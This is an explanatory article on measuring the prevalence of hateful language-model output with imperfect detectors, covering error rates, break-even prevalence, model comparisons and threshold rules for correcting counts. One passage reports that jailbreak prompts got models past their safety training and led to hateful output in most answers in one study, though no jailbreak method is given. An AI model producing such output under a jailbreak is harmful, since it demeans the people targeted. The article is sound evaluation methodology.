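# Measuring how much of a model's output is hateful with an imperfect hate-speech detector

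## What is counted, and how a detector's errors are described

A large language model writes text in reply to prompts, and some of that text can be hate speech, which is roughly text that attacks or demeans people for their religion, ethnicity, sex, disability or a similar trait. Developers and outside researchers want to know how much of a model's output is hateful. Nobody can read millions of outputs, so they usually use a hate-speech detector, a program that labels each output hateful or not. The flagged share is the share of outputs that the detector labels hateful, and reports often present it as the amount of hate.

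If the detector never erred, the share of outputs it flags would equal the share that is hateful. Real detectors miss some hateful outputs and flag some harmless ones ("harmless" here means only "not hateful"; the text may still be rude, false or dangerous). People want to know the prevalence, which is the true share of a stated set of outputs that is hateful under a stated definition. The flagged share is a crude estimate of it. Even without detector errors, a figure can mislead if nobody wrote down the definition or the set.

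### The definition

There is no agreed definition of hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on a checklist-based detector, notes that legal, institutional and scholarly definitions differ in what they cover and in their thresholds for enforcement. The United Nations definition, which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) adopted for the labelled model outputs in *HATEBENCH*, covers any pejorative or discriminatory language about people on the basis of who they are. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, require a clear intention to incite harm or promote hatred. A model output that only expresses a sneering stereotype is therefore hate speech under the UN definition, but arguably not under Zhang and Luo's.

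In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) measured how much the definition of hate can change a count, using posts from seven state-backed influence campaigns on Twitter. These posts came from people and bots, not a model, but the problem is the same. The detector looked for hostile or divisive content about an out-group, and on 100 hand-labelled items, 96% of its flags were right. Of the 5,457 items it flagged from the campaigns, 50.1% attacked people for their identity, 30.4% attacked parties or politicians, and 19.5% attacked states and their foreign policy. Only 18.7% were both identity-based and either dehumanizing or inciting.

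Reporting the whole flagged set as hate, which Ferrara describes as increasingly common, overstates the amount of hate about twofold. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sorting rule agrees only moderately with a human expert. The overstatement is more robust, since the factor stayed between 1.5 and 2.2 when Ferrara varied the definition of "identity" from the widest defensible one to the narrowest. The overstatement also varies a lot between campaigns. Identity attacks made up 68.0% of the flagged posts in one campaign and 3.9% in another, so ranking campaigns by flagged share would compare quite different things.

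This detector made few false alarms by its own definition of "hateful", but about half its flags were false alarms by the narrower definition. An error rate therefore depends on both the detector and the definition, and a published rate is of no use to someone who defines "hateful" differently.

### The set of outputs

A description of the set of outputs has to include the model that produced them, the prompts, the sampling settings, and what counts as one output.

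"Which model" can be ambiguous, because people often use a model with filters and other safeguards in place, while testers often run it without them. Sampling settings also matter, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The main setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Shen and colleagues set it to 1.0 and ran every prompt three times.

Counting conversations instead of responses can change the measured prevalence by a factor of ten. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses in 10,000 conversations of ten responses each, and 1,000 of the responses are hateful. The prevalence is 1% if we count responses. If we count conversations with at least one hateful response, the prevalence is 1% when the hateful responses make up all of 100 conversations, and 10% when each is in a different conversation.

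Refusals cause more trouble in practice. Shen and colleagues collected 11,016 outputs from six models and had three people label them. They found 3,641 hateful outputs, 4,197 that were not hateful, and 3,178 in which the model declined to answer. Leave the refusals out and 46% of 7,838 outputs are hateful. Keep them and it is 33% of 11,016. A third of the outputs came from models in their original state and two thirds from models under a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safety training, and the choice of denominator matters in both groups:

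| State of the model | Outputs | Refusals | Hateful | Hateful share, refusals left out | Hateful share, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,672 | 1,281 | 340 | 14% | 9% |
| Jailbroken | 7,344 | 1,897 | 3,301 | 61% | 45% |
| All | 11,016 | 3,178 | 3,641 | 46% | 33% |

Counting refusals also changes comparisons between models. Without refusals, 62% of Vicuna's responses are hateful, against 45% of Baichuan2's. With refusals, the figures are nearly equal, at 38% and 37%, because Vicuna refused about twice as often. Refusals belong in the denominator when the question is how often a request ends in hate, but not when it is how often an actual answer is hateful. Shen and colleagues were testing detectors, so leaving refusals out was reasonable. Anyone who reports a percentage should say whether it includes them.

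### Prompts that provoke hate

Most safety tests use prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them, so the same model can appear safe or unsafe depending on which prompts were chosen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that product, reports that an automatic grader found no unsafe responses on the standard set of hate prompts. On a harder set of long conversations, it rated 7.4% of responses unsafe for non-violent hate and 10.9% for threatening hate.

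Neither set shows what happens in ordinary use. The best evidence on that comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, who had access to real ChatGPT traffic. They ran a grader over the final response in hundreds of thousands of conversations and set the rates beside those on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For hate, the two compare as follows:

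| Model | Flagged per 100,000 responses in ordinary use | Flagged per 100,000 on challenging prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 11,700 | about 1,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | 15,900 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 2,100 | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 5,700 | about 150 |

The gap of two or three orders of magnitude varies between models, so one can't correct for it by dividing by a constant. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate on challenging prompts fell by half while the rate in ordinary use more than tripled. Williams and colleagues tried to convert one rate to the other by fitting a curve to the three earlier models. The curve predicted a rate of 18.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 in ordinary use, but they later observed 39.0. Even this prediction relied on three past measurements of ordinary use, which an outsider would not have.

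The two hate rates did move in the same direction from each release to the next, and the challenging prompts also show how a model behaves in rare situations. But these prompts don't measure how often a model produces hateful output in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns about a similar test set that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

The ordinary-use figures also need care, because they are flagged shares and Williams and colleagues caution that their graders may be imperfect. The figures cover only users who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Outsiders have to use other data. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023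 and 2024, and had newer models rewrite the last response. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the resulting rates differed from those in real traffic by a factor of about three on average. That is far more accurate than the estimates from challenging prompts, but still a large error if the question is whether hate has doubled.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Now suppose that the definition and the set are both fixed. Take 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are hateful, so the prevalence is 1%. That is a round number and on the high side: Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found 0.29% in a representative sample of one day's tweets, judged by Twitter's own policy. A detector labels all 100,000, and each output lands in one of four cells:

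| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 600 (hits) | 400 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 98,802 (correct passes) | 99,000 |
| Total | 798 | 99,202 | 100,000 |

The flagged share is 798 out of 100,000, or 0.798%. Four other rates describe how the detector did:

- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of hateful outputs that the detector flags: 600 of 1,000, or 0.60.
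- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless outputs that it flags: 198 of 99,000, or 0.2%. Medical writers more often give specificity, which is one minus this rate, here 99.8%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are hateful: 600 of 798, or about 75%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all outputs that it labels correctly: 600 plus 98,802, out of 100,000, or 99.4%.

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so adding more harmless outputs of the same kind changes neither. Precision uses counts from both rows, so it depends on how common hate is. If half of the 100,000 outputs were hateful, the same detector would make 30,000 hits and 100 false alarms, for a precision of 99.7%. If only 100 were hateful, it would make 60 hits and about 200 false alarms, for a precision of 23%. Precision measured on a test set rich in hate is therefore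 a poor estimate of precision where hate is rare.

### Why high accuracy means little here

An accuracy of 99.4% is only slightly better than the 99.0% that a detector would get by never flagging anything, since it would be right about all 99,000 harmless outputs. At the rate of 39 hateful outputs per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, such a detector would be 99.96% accurate.

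The reason is visible if one writes accuracy out in terms of the other rates:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

At a prevalence of 1%, recall has a weight of 0.01 in accuracy. If the false positive rate is 0.2%, a detector that catches every hateful output has an accuracy of 99.8%, and one that catches none has an accuracy of 98.8%, only one percentage point lower.

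Accuracy doesn't determine the count either. In this example, an accuracy of 99.4% means 598 errors, which could be misses, false alarms or a mix of both. The true share is 1%, so the detector would flag 402 outputs (0.4%) if all the errors were misses and 1,598 (1.6%) if all were false alarms.

Some papers instead report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example, F1 for the hateful class is 0.67, which is low enough to suggest a problem. Researchers can also calculate F1 across both classes, hateful and harmless, in two ways. For micro-averaged F1, they pool the hits, misses and false alarms of both classes before doing the calculation. A hateful output that the detector misses is then also a false alarm for the harmless class, so every error counts once as a miss and once as a false alarm, and the score equals accuracy, 0.994. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of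 the two classes' separate F1 scores, which is 0.83 here.

Zhang and Luo found in 2018 that most studies of hate detection reported micro-averages, and objected that these can mask poor performance on the rare class. In one earlier study that reported results by class, the best F1 for sexist messages was 47 percentage points below the micro-averaged score for the whole dataset. In another, the gap was 11 points. The compilers of the datasets Zhang and Luo examined had gathered tweets by keyword or hashtag, and between 5.8% and 31.6% of the tweets were hateful. Where hate is rarer than that, the harmless class dominates the micro-average even more.

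### Finding hateful outputs and estimating their share

All of these rates grew out of the job of finding: a moderator wants the hateful texts, and each wrong label is a cost. Someone who wants only the prevalence has a different job, and may prefer a different detector. Suppose the detector in the example made 400 false alarms where it now makes 198. Its precision would drop from 75% to 60%, and its accuracy would drop too. It would also flag exactly 1,000 outputs, which is the right number. As a tool for finding hate it would be worse, since a moderator would get the same 600 hateful outputs mixed with twice as many false alarms. Yet its count would be perfect, because 400 wrong flags happen to stand in for 400 missed outputs. (The luck would not survive a move to a set with more or less hate in it.)

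Machine-learning researchers treat estimating shares as a separate task, which they call quantification. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) explains that quantification differs from classification in its assumptions as well as its aims. Classification usually assumes that new data resemble the training data, including in how common each class is, while quantification is meant for cases where prevalence may differ from one set to the next. The obvious method, labelling every item and counting the labels, is called "classify and count" and has a poor reputation. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) calls it a weak method and found that it estimated prevalence poorly.

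Anyone who reports the flagged share as the amount of hate is using classify and count. The error in the resulting count is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses. Here that is 198 minus 400, so the count is 202 below the true number of hateful outputs.

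## Why the share of flagged outputs differs from the share that is hateful

The detector in the running example misses 40% of hateful outputs, but its count is only 20% too low because false alarms offset about half of the misses. With more false alarms or less hate, its count would be too high. The size and direction of the error depend on recall, the false positive rate and prevalence.

### The equation for the flagged share

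Every flagged output is either a hit or a false alarm. The share of outputs that are hits is recall times prevalence. The share that are false alarms is the false positive rate times the share of harmless outputs. Adding the two gives

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

For the running example that is 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.002 × 0.99 = 0.00798, the 0.798% found earlier by counting.

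The equation comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the same equation for language models that grade other models' answers.

When hate is rare, the flagged share is much more sensitive to the false positive rate than to recall. At a prevalence of 1%, raising recall by ten percentage points adds 100 flags per 100,000 outputs, and raising the false positive rate by just a tenth of a point adds 99. A report that gives recall precisely but the false positive rate only as "under 1%" therefore leaves out the more important number. With a recall of 0.60, the flagged share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%. At a false positive rate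 of 2%, the detector would make 1,980 false alarms per 100,000 outputs and flag 2.6% of outputs, although only 1% are hateful.

The flagged share is a weighted average of recall and the false positive rate, so for any detector better than chance it can't fall below the false positive rate, even if the model never produces hate. This matters more as models get safer. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated Shen and colleagues' experiment with newer models, using GPT-5-mini to label the outputs. GPT-5-mini labelled none of the outputs from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS as hateful, even with jailbreak prompts. It makes mistakes, though it agreed with people on all the outputs they checked from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. If its labels are right, every flag on the three models' outputs is a false positive, and ranking the models by flagged share would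 only rank them by false positive rate.

The same reasoning limits how high the false positive rate can be. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, the grader flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5 responses for hate, so its false positive rate there was at most about 0.011%. Even at a rate as low as 0.010%, nearly all of those flags would be false positives.

### Recall against precision

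There are two ways to write the number of hits: recall times the number of hateful outputs, or precision times the number of flagged outputs. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

flagged share ÷ prevalence = recall ÷ precision

In the running example, recall divided by precision is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80, so the flagged share is four fifths of the true hateful share. The flagged share is too low only when recall is below precision, so a detector that misses a lot of hate can still overcount it if its precision is even lower.

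In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) trained a detector to sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, language that was only offensive, and neither. Human coders had labeled 5% of the tweets as hate speech. For that class, the detector's recall was 0.61 and its precision 0.44, so it flagged about 1.4 times as many tweets as the coders had, or roughly 7% of the sample. Averaged over all three classes, precision was 0.91 and recall 0.90, and these averages don't show the overcount.

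This detector flagged more tweets than were hateful, even though it missed 39% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only about 5% of the offensive ones and 2% of the innocuous ones. Davidson and colleagues had gathered the tweets by searching for words on a list of hate terms, and the sample held about 15 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones. The wrongly flagged offensive tweets therefore made up 3.8% of the whole sample, while the missed hateful tweets made up only about 2%. Many of the false alarms were slurs in everyday banter or lines from rap songs, and Davidson and colleagues note that calling these hate speech overestimates its prevalence.

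Tonneau and colleagues tested the best available detector for each language on ordinary tweets and found that offensive language remains the main cause of false alarms. They also tested GPT-5.1, which reached high recall only at very low precision, so counting its flags would greatly overstate the amount of hate.

One detector can also overstate the hateful share of a set of texts while another understates it. Excluding refusals, 46% of the model outputs that Shen and colleagues labelled were hateful. Google's Perspective, a widely used commercial detector, had a recall of 0.867 and a precision of 0.774 on these outputs, which means it flagged 52% of them. TweetHate, an open-source detector, had a recall of 0.808 and a precision of 0.892, which means it flagged 42%.

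The recall and precision in the ratio must both be measured on the set being counted. On a test set that is half hateful, the example detector has a precision of 99.7%, and the ratio of 0.60 suggests a 40% undercount. At a prevalence of 0.2%, its precision is 38% and it overcounts by 60%. So even if a detector has high precision and low recall on a benchmark, the share it flags in another set can exceed the share that is hateful.

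### Break-even prevalence

The count is right when misses and false alarms are equal in number. Writing "miss rate" for one minus recall, this happens when

miss rate × prevalence = false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for prevalence gives

break-even prevalence = false positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + miss rate)

For the running detector this is 0.002 ÷ 0.402, or about 0.5%. Lee and colleagues write the error in a form that makes its direction easy to see:

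flagged share − prevalence = (false positive rate + miss rate) × (break-even prevalence − prevalence)

The flagged share is too high below the break-even prevalence and too low above it. Here is the running detector at several prevalences:

| True prevalence | Hits per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Flagged share | Flagged share ÷ prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 30 | 200 | 0.23% | 4.6 |
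| 0.2% | 120 | 200 | 0.32% | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 199 | 0.50% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 600 | 198 | 0.80% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 190 | 3.19% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 100 | 30.10% | 0.60 |

The value in the last column approaches recall as hate becomes common, because false alarms then add little to the flagged share, and it grows without limit as hate becomes rare. The flagged share can therefore understate the hateful share by at most 40%, but it can overstate it by any factor.

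The break-even point is sensitive to the false positive rate. Raising that rate from 0.2% to 2% moves the break-even point from a prevalence of 0.5% to 4.8%, and the detector overcounts at every prevalence below that.

The flagged share and the detector's two error rates are enough to tell whether the flagged share is too high or too low, without already knowing the true prevalence. For any detector better than chance, the true prevalence is on the same side of break-even as the flagged share, but further away. With break-even at 0.5%, a flagged share of 0.80% means the true prevalence is above 0.80%, and a flagged share of 0.32% means it is below 0.32%. Solving the equation for prevalence also gives the size of the correction. This works only if the error rates are right for the set being measured. When the flagged share is close to break-even, small errors in those rates can change whether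 it appears too high or too low.

### Why a matching total does not validate a detector

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open language models label 500 tweets as hateful or not. According to the human labels, 215 of the tweets (43.0%) were hateful. With a plain prompt, one of the models, Zephyr, also labelled 215 tweets as hateful, but it missed 68 of the hateful tweets (31.6%) and wrongly flagged 68 of the others (23.9%).

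Those error rates put Zephyr's break-even prevalence at 43%, so the sample happened to contain the one share of hate that Zephyr would count correctly. The other two models had no such luck:

| Model | Miss rate | False positive rate | Break-even prevalence | Flagged share from the equation | Flagged share Kotte reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 92% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
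| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 89% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

The equation necessarily reproduces all three shares because the error rates and the shares come from the same tweets. Its result is a prediction only when someone applies the error rates to other text.

Zephyr flagged about the right share of tweets in Kotte's sample, but that is weak evidence that it would do so in other samples. If its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 28% of a set in which 10% of tweets were hateful, and 24% of a set in which 1% were. A program that flagged 43% of tweets at random would also have matched the total on Kotte's sample, even though it could not tell hateful tweets from others.

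A detector that makes fewer errors can give a less accurate count. When Kotte asked Zephyr to reason briefly before answering, Zephyr's miss rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%. Its flagged share rose to 47.0%, which by the equation implies a false positive rate of about 22%, slightly lower than before. Both kinds of error became less common, but the count went from exactly right to 20 tweets too high. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) notes that accuracy depends on the total number of misses and false positives, while the error in the count depends on the difference between the two numbers. Here the total fell from 136 to about 107, while the difference rose from 0 to 20.

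The match also depended on the wording of the prompt. Zephyr flagged 40.4% of the same tweets with a prompt that stressed safety and 36.6% with one that told it to act as a plain labelling function. Validating a detector requires comparing its labels with human labels item by item and measuring the miss rate and the false positive rate separately.

### Differences between models

People often want to compare models and don't need the exact level. They may hope that a detector's errors cancel when they subtract one flagged share from another. The errors do not cancel, even if the detector has the same error rates on both models. Subtracting the equation for one model from the equation for the other gives

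measured difference = (recall − false positive rate) × true difference

The quantity in brackets is Youden's J, which is 0.598 for the running detector. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives this result for automatic judges that compare two versions of an AI agent. If J is positive, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small.

Suppose 1% of model A's outputs and 0.2% of model B's are hateful, and the detector flags 0.80% and 0.32% respectively. The difference between the models shrinks from 0.80 percentage points to 0.48, and the ratio shrinks even more, from 5 to 2.5. The errors don't cancel because, as Crayton (2026) points out in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, equal error rates do not produce equal bias when prevalence differs. Model A's prevalence is above break-even, so its flagged share is 0.20 points too low, while model B's is below break-even,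 so its flagged share is 0.12 points too high.

If the detector's error rates differ between models, the model that produces less hate can have the higher flagged share. Suppose model B produces a fifth as much hate as model A but swears a lot, so the detector's false positive rate on its outputs is 1% instead of 0.2%. Model B's flagged share is then 1.12%, which is higher than model A's.

Shen and colleagues found that Perspective's false alarm rate differed between two real models. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless outputs but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Profanity appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless outputs and 53% of GPT-4's. Excluding refusals, 72% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 31% of GPT-4's were hateful. False alarms therefore made up 5% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 37% of GPT-4's, which is more than the share of GPT-4's outputs that were hateful. If Perspective's recall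 on both models was 0.867, its average across all six models, the gap of 41 percentage points in hateful outputs would appear as a gap of about 4 points in flagged outputs.

In a different kind of grading, judges' errors reversed the ranking of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two language models judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind and the other's put it 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's.

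A detector can have a good overall score and still misstate how much two sets of outputs differ. Crayton studied an automatic scorer that detected unsupported factual claims in models' replies with an F1 of 0.916. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more such claims when the user expressed certainty than when the user asked neutrally. A separate language model, used as the reference rater, found a difference of 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

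### Changes over time

Tracking one model or product over several months is also a comparison. If the detector's error rates stay fixed, real changes look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the true prevalence from 0.2% to 0.1%, the share flagged by the detector in the running example falls only from 0.32% to 0.26%, or about a fifth.

The error rates may change over time, even if the detector stays the same. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful vocabulary changes, cites studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data. The error rates can also change when a new version of a model writes differently. Li found such a change in language models that judged computer code, which accepted failed attempts more often when the coding agent was more capable. Companies may also update or withdraw a commercial detector. OpenAI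 has retired the moderation model that Shen and colleagues tested, and Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Google had changed Perspective since then.

A change in the flagged share can therefore have more than one cause. Suppose the detector flags 0.80% of outputs one month and 1.00% a few months later. Prevalence may have risen from 1% to about 1.3%, or it may have stayed at 1% while the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, perhaps because a new version of the model swears more. Both cases produce the same flagged shares, so distinguishing them requires human labels from both periods.

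## Where to set the threshold: precision against recall

Most detectors score each output, and a program flags those that reach a threshold. The recall of 0.60 and false positive rate of 0.2% in the running example apply to one threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate both rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls, because the newly flagged outputs have lower scores and a smaller share of them are hateful.

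To put numbers on this, suppose that the scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve, and that the scores of hateful outputs follow the same curve shifted up by 3.13 standard deviations. (*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* simulates detectors in the same way, with smaller shifts.) With that shift, one threshold reproduces the running detector exactly, and the others follow from the curves. For 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of them hateful:

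| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless score | Recall | False positive rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.36 | 0.02% | 356 | 23 | 94% |
| 2.88 (running example) | 0.60 | 0.2% | 600 | 198 | 75% |
| 2.71 | 0.66 | 0.34% | 664 | 336 | 66% |
| 2.00 | 0.87 | 2.3% | 871 | 2,252 | 28% |
| 1.57 | 0.94 | 5.9% | 941 | 5,815 | 14% |

Real scores are less tidy, but the trade-off is the same.

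### Two curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. Average precision summarizes the curve in one number. It is calculated by ranking the outputs from highest score to lowest, finding the precision at each hateful output (the hateful share of that output and all those above it), and taking the mean. If three of ten outputs are hateful and they rank first, third and sixth, the precisions at those ranks are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so average precision is 0.72.

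The other common plot is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows recall against the false positive rate. According to *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003), it was common in medical decision making before machine-learning researchers adopted it. Its usual summary is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random hateful output scores higher than a random harmless one. In the list of ten, the hateful output scores higher in 17 of the 21 hateful–harmless pairs, so the area is 0.81.

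If we replace each harmless output with ten identical copies, hate becomes rarer. The area under the ROC curve is still 0.81, since 170 of 210 pairs are in the right order. Average precision drops from 0.72 to 0.42, because ten harmless outputs now rank above the second hateful one and thirty rank above the third.

This is why an ROC curve can look reassuring when hate is rare. The bell-curve detector has an area under the curve of 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. At the threshold of 2.00, it catches 87% of hateful outputs with a false positive rate of 2.3%, which puts it near the ideal top left corner of the plot. But at a prevalence of 1%, nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. The thresholds with a precision above 60% all have false positive rates below 0.5%, so they are crowded against the left edge of an ordinary ROC plot.

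### Precision depends on how common hate is

Dividing hits by all flags gives precision as a function of prevalence:

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ [recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio:

hits ÷ false alarms = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (hateful outputs ÷ harmless outputs)

For the running detector, recall divided by the false positive rate is 300. At a prevalence of 1% there is one hateful output for every 99 harmless ones, so there are about three hits per false alarm, and precision is 75%. Once there are more than 300 harmless outputs for each hateful one, at a prevalence of about 0.33%, most flags are wrong. The table includes the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, and the last column gives precision at the lower threshold of 2.00:

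| Prevalence | Hits per 100,000, at recall 0.60 | False alarms per 100,000, at recall 0.60 | Precision at recall 0.60 | Precision at recall 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,000 | 100 | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 600 | 198 | 75% | 28% |
| 0.29% | 174 | 199 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 200 | 23% | 4% |

Raising recall from 0.60 to 0.87 lowers precision by about two percentage points on a balanced test set, but by 47 points at a prevalence of 1%. A precision-recall curve from a balanced set therefore doesn't describe the detector's performance where hate is rare, and a threshold chosen from that curve will probably be much too low.

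Knowing the prevalence of the test set, one can work back from precision and recall to the false positive rate, and from there to precision at any other prevalence. Perspective's results on the outputs that Shen and colleagues labelled, for example, imply a false positive rate of about 22%. With the same error rates at a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be about 4%. (It would probably do better than that on everyday text, since many of the harmless outputs in that test were profane replies to prompts about hate.)

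The conversion also magnifies small uncertainties. If a detector with a recall of 0.60 has a precision of 99.7% on a balanced set, its precision at 1% prevalence is 75%. If its precision on the balanced set is 99.0%, its precision at 1% prevalence is 50%. A test set with 1,000 harmless outputs is too small to distinguish these cases reliably, because the expected number of false alarms is two in the first case and six in the second.

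### Blocking, reviewing and counting

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged output. If a program blocks flagged outputs automatically, each false alarm deprives a user of a harmless answer. A lower threshold makes sense when people review the flagged outputs, because each false alarm then takes only a little of a reviewer's time.

Forman and Suermondt (2009), in *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class*, a patent from Hewlett-Packard, give the standard rule for such choices, which they take from medical decision making. In terms of costs, it is worth lowering the threshold as long as

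gain in recall ÷ gain in false positive rate > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (harmless outputs ÷ hateful outputs)

Lowering the threshold from 2.88 to 2.00 in the example adds 271 hits and 2,054 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A company might accept that ratio if flagged outputs are reviewed, but not if they are blocked. The relevant precision is that of the additional flags, which is 12% here, much lower than the 28% for all flags at the new threshold.

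Reviewers can often read only a fixed number of outputs, so the ranking matters more than the threshold. A team that can read about 3,100 outputs should read the 3,100 with the highest scores, and would find about 870 of the 1,000 hateful ones.

A threshold at which misses and false alarms cancel gives the right count at only one prevalence. In the example, that threshold is 2.71, where the detector makes 336 of each and flags exactly 1,000 outputs, and the break-even prevalence is 1%. On a set where 0.1% of outputs are hateful, the same threshold flags 0.41%, about four times the true share. Keeping the count right would mean moving the threshold each time prevalence changed, which requires already knowing the prevalence.

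Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calls this method "ill-conceived" for that reason. Matching the detector's training data to the expected prevalence doesn't solve the problem. In tests on news and medical texts where 20% of items belonged to the class of interest, Forman got the best plain counts from classifiers trained on data where about 30% did.

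### Forman's rules for choosing a threshold

The alternative is to accept an inaccurate flagged share and correct it afterwards, by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing the result by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. If the error rates were known exactly, any threshold with a positive J would work. In practice they are estimates, and dividing by a small J magnifies their errors. When J is 0.1, an error in the flagged share becomes ten times as large in the corrected share.

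The default threshold can make the gap between recall and the false positive rate very small. Classifiers are usually trained for high accuracy, and when a class is rare, a classifier can be accurate while almost never predicting it. Forman and Suermondt show a classifier that separates the classes well at its default threshold when half of its training examples are positive (in the class of interest). When only about 2% are positive, the default threshold flags nothing. Recall and the false positive rate are then both zero, so the correction divides zero by zero. The scores may still rank positive items above most others, in which case a lower threshold can make the correction usable.

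Forman proposed several ways to choose that threshold, which QuaPy, a software library for quantification, implements:

- **Equal error rates:** choose the threshold at which the miss rate equals the false positive rate.
- **Largest gap:** choose the threshold that maximises recall minus the false positive rate, so that the correction divides by as large a number as possible.
- **Recall of one half:** choose the threshold with recall closest to 0.5, which at least rules out a detector that flags nothing.
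- **Median sweep:** calculate a corrected estimate at every threshold and take the median. One version drops thresholds where the gap is 0.25 or less. The median protects against a few thresholds whose error rates happen to be badly estimated.

Equal error rates can produce very different numbers of errors. In the bell-curve example, the first two rules both choose a threshold of 1.57, where the miss rate and the false positive rate are both 5.9%. Harmless outputs outnumber hateful ones 99 to 1, so in 100,000 outputs the detector misses 59 hateful ones and raises 5,815 false alarms. It flags 6.8% of outputs. Subtracting the false positive rate of 5.87% from that share, then dividing by 0.88 (the hit rate minus the false positive rate), gives the correct estimate of 1%.

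A moderator would hardly ever want this threshold. Under the cost rule, the threshold with the largest gap is the best choice at 1% prevalence only if one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. Forman and Suermondt accept that their thresholds can make a classifier worse at labelling individual items in exchange for a more accurate total. When hate is rare, the threshold with the largest gap may not even give the smallest error after correction, because it has a higher false positive rate to subtract.

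### How the rules perform

Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, tested these rules and 20 other methods on 40 datasets, covering subjects from credit card defaults to spam. They varied the share of positive items from 5% to 90% in the training data and, separately, from 0% to 90% in the test data. The table gives the average error in estimated prevalence, along with a second measure that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 and penalises methods heavily for nearly missing the rarer class:

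| Method | Average error, percentage points | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count of flags | 26.5 | 0.300 |
| Correction at the default threshold | 16.2 | 0.254 |
| Correction, recall of one half | 6.6 | 0.082 |
| Correction, equal error rates | 5.2 | 0.059 |
| Correction, largest gap | 4.9 | 0.037 |
| Correction, median sweep | 4.4 | 0.040 |

Each of the four rules for choosing a threshold removed more than half of the error that remained after correction at the default threshold. The difference was extreme on a dataset of about 100,000 matches of the video game Dota 2. Plain counts were off by 42 points on average, and correction at the default threshold increased the error to 54 points. All four rules brought it below 3 points. A near-zero gap at the default threshold would produce this pattern.

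The differences among the best rules are small, and which of the top two comes first depends on the measure. More accurate classifiers did not help much. When Schumacher and colleagues tuned the classifiers for accuracy, plain counts improved, but the median sweep, the largest gap and equal error rates seemed to do slightly worse.

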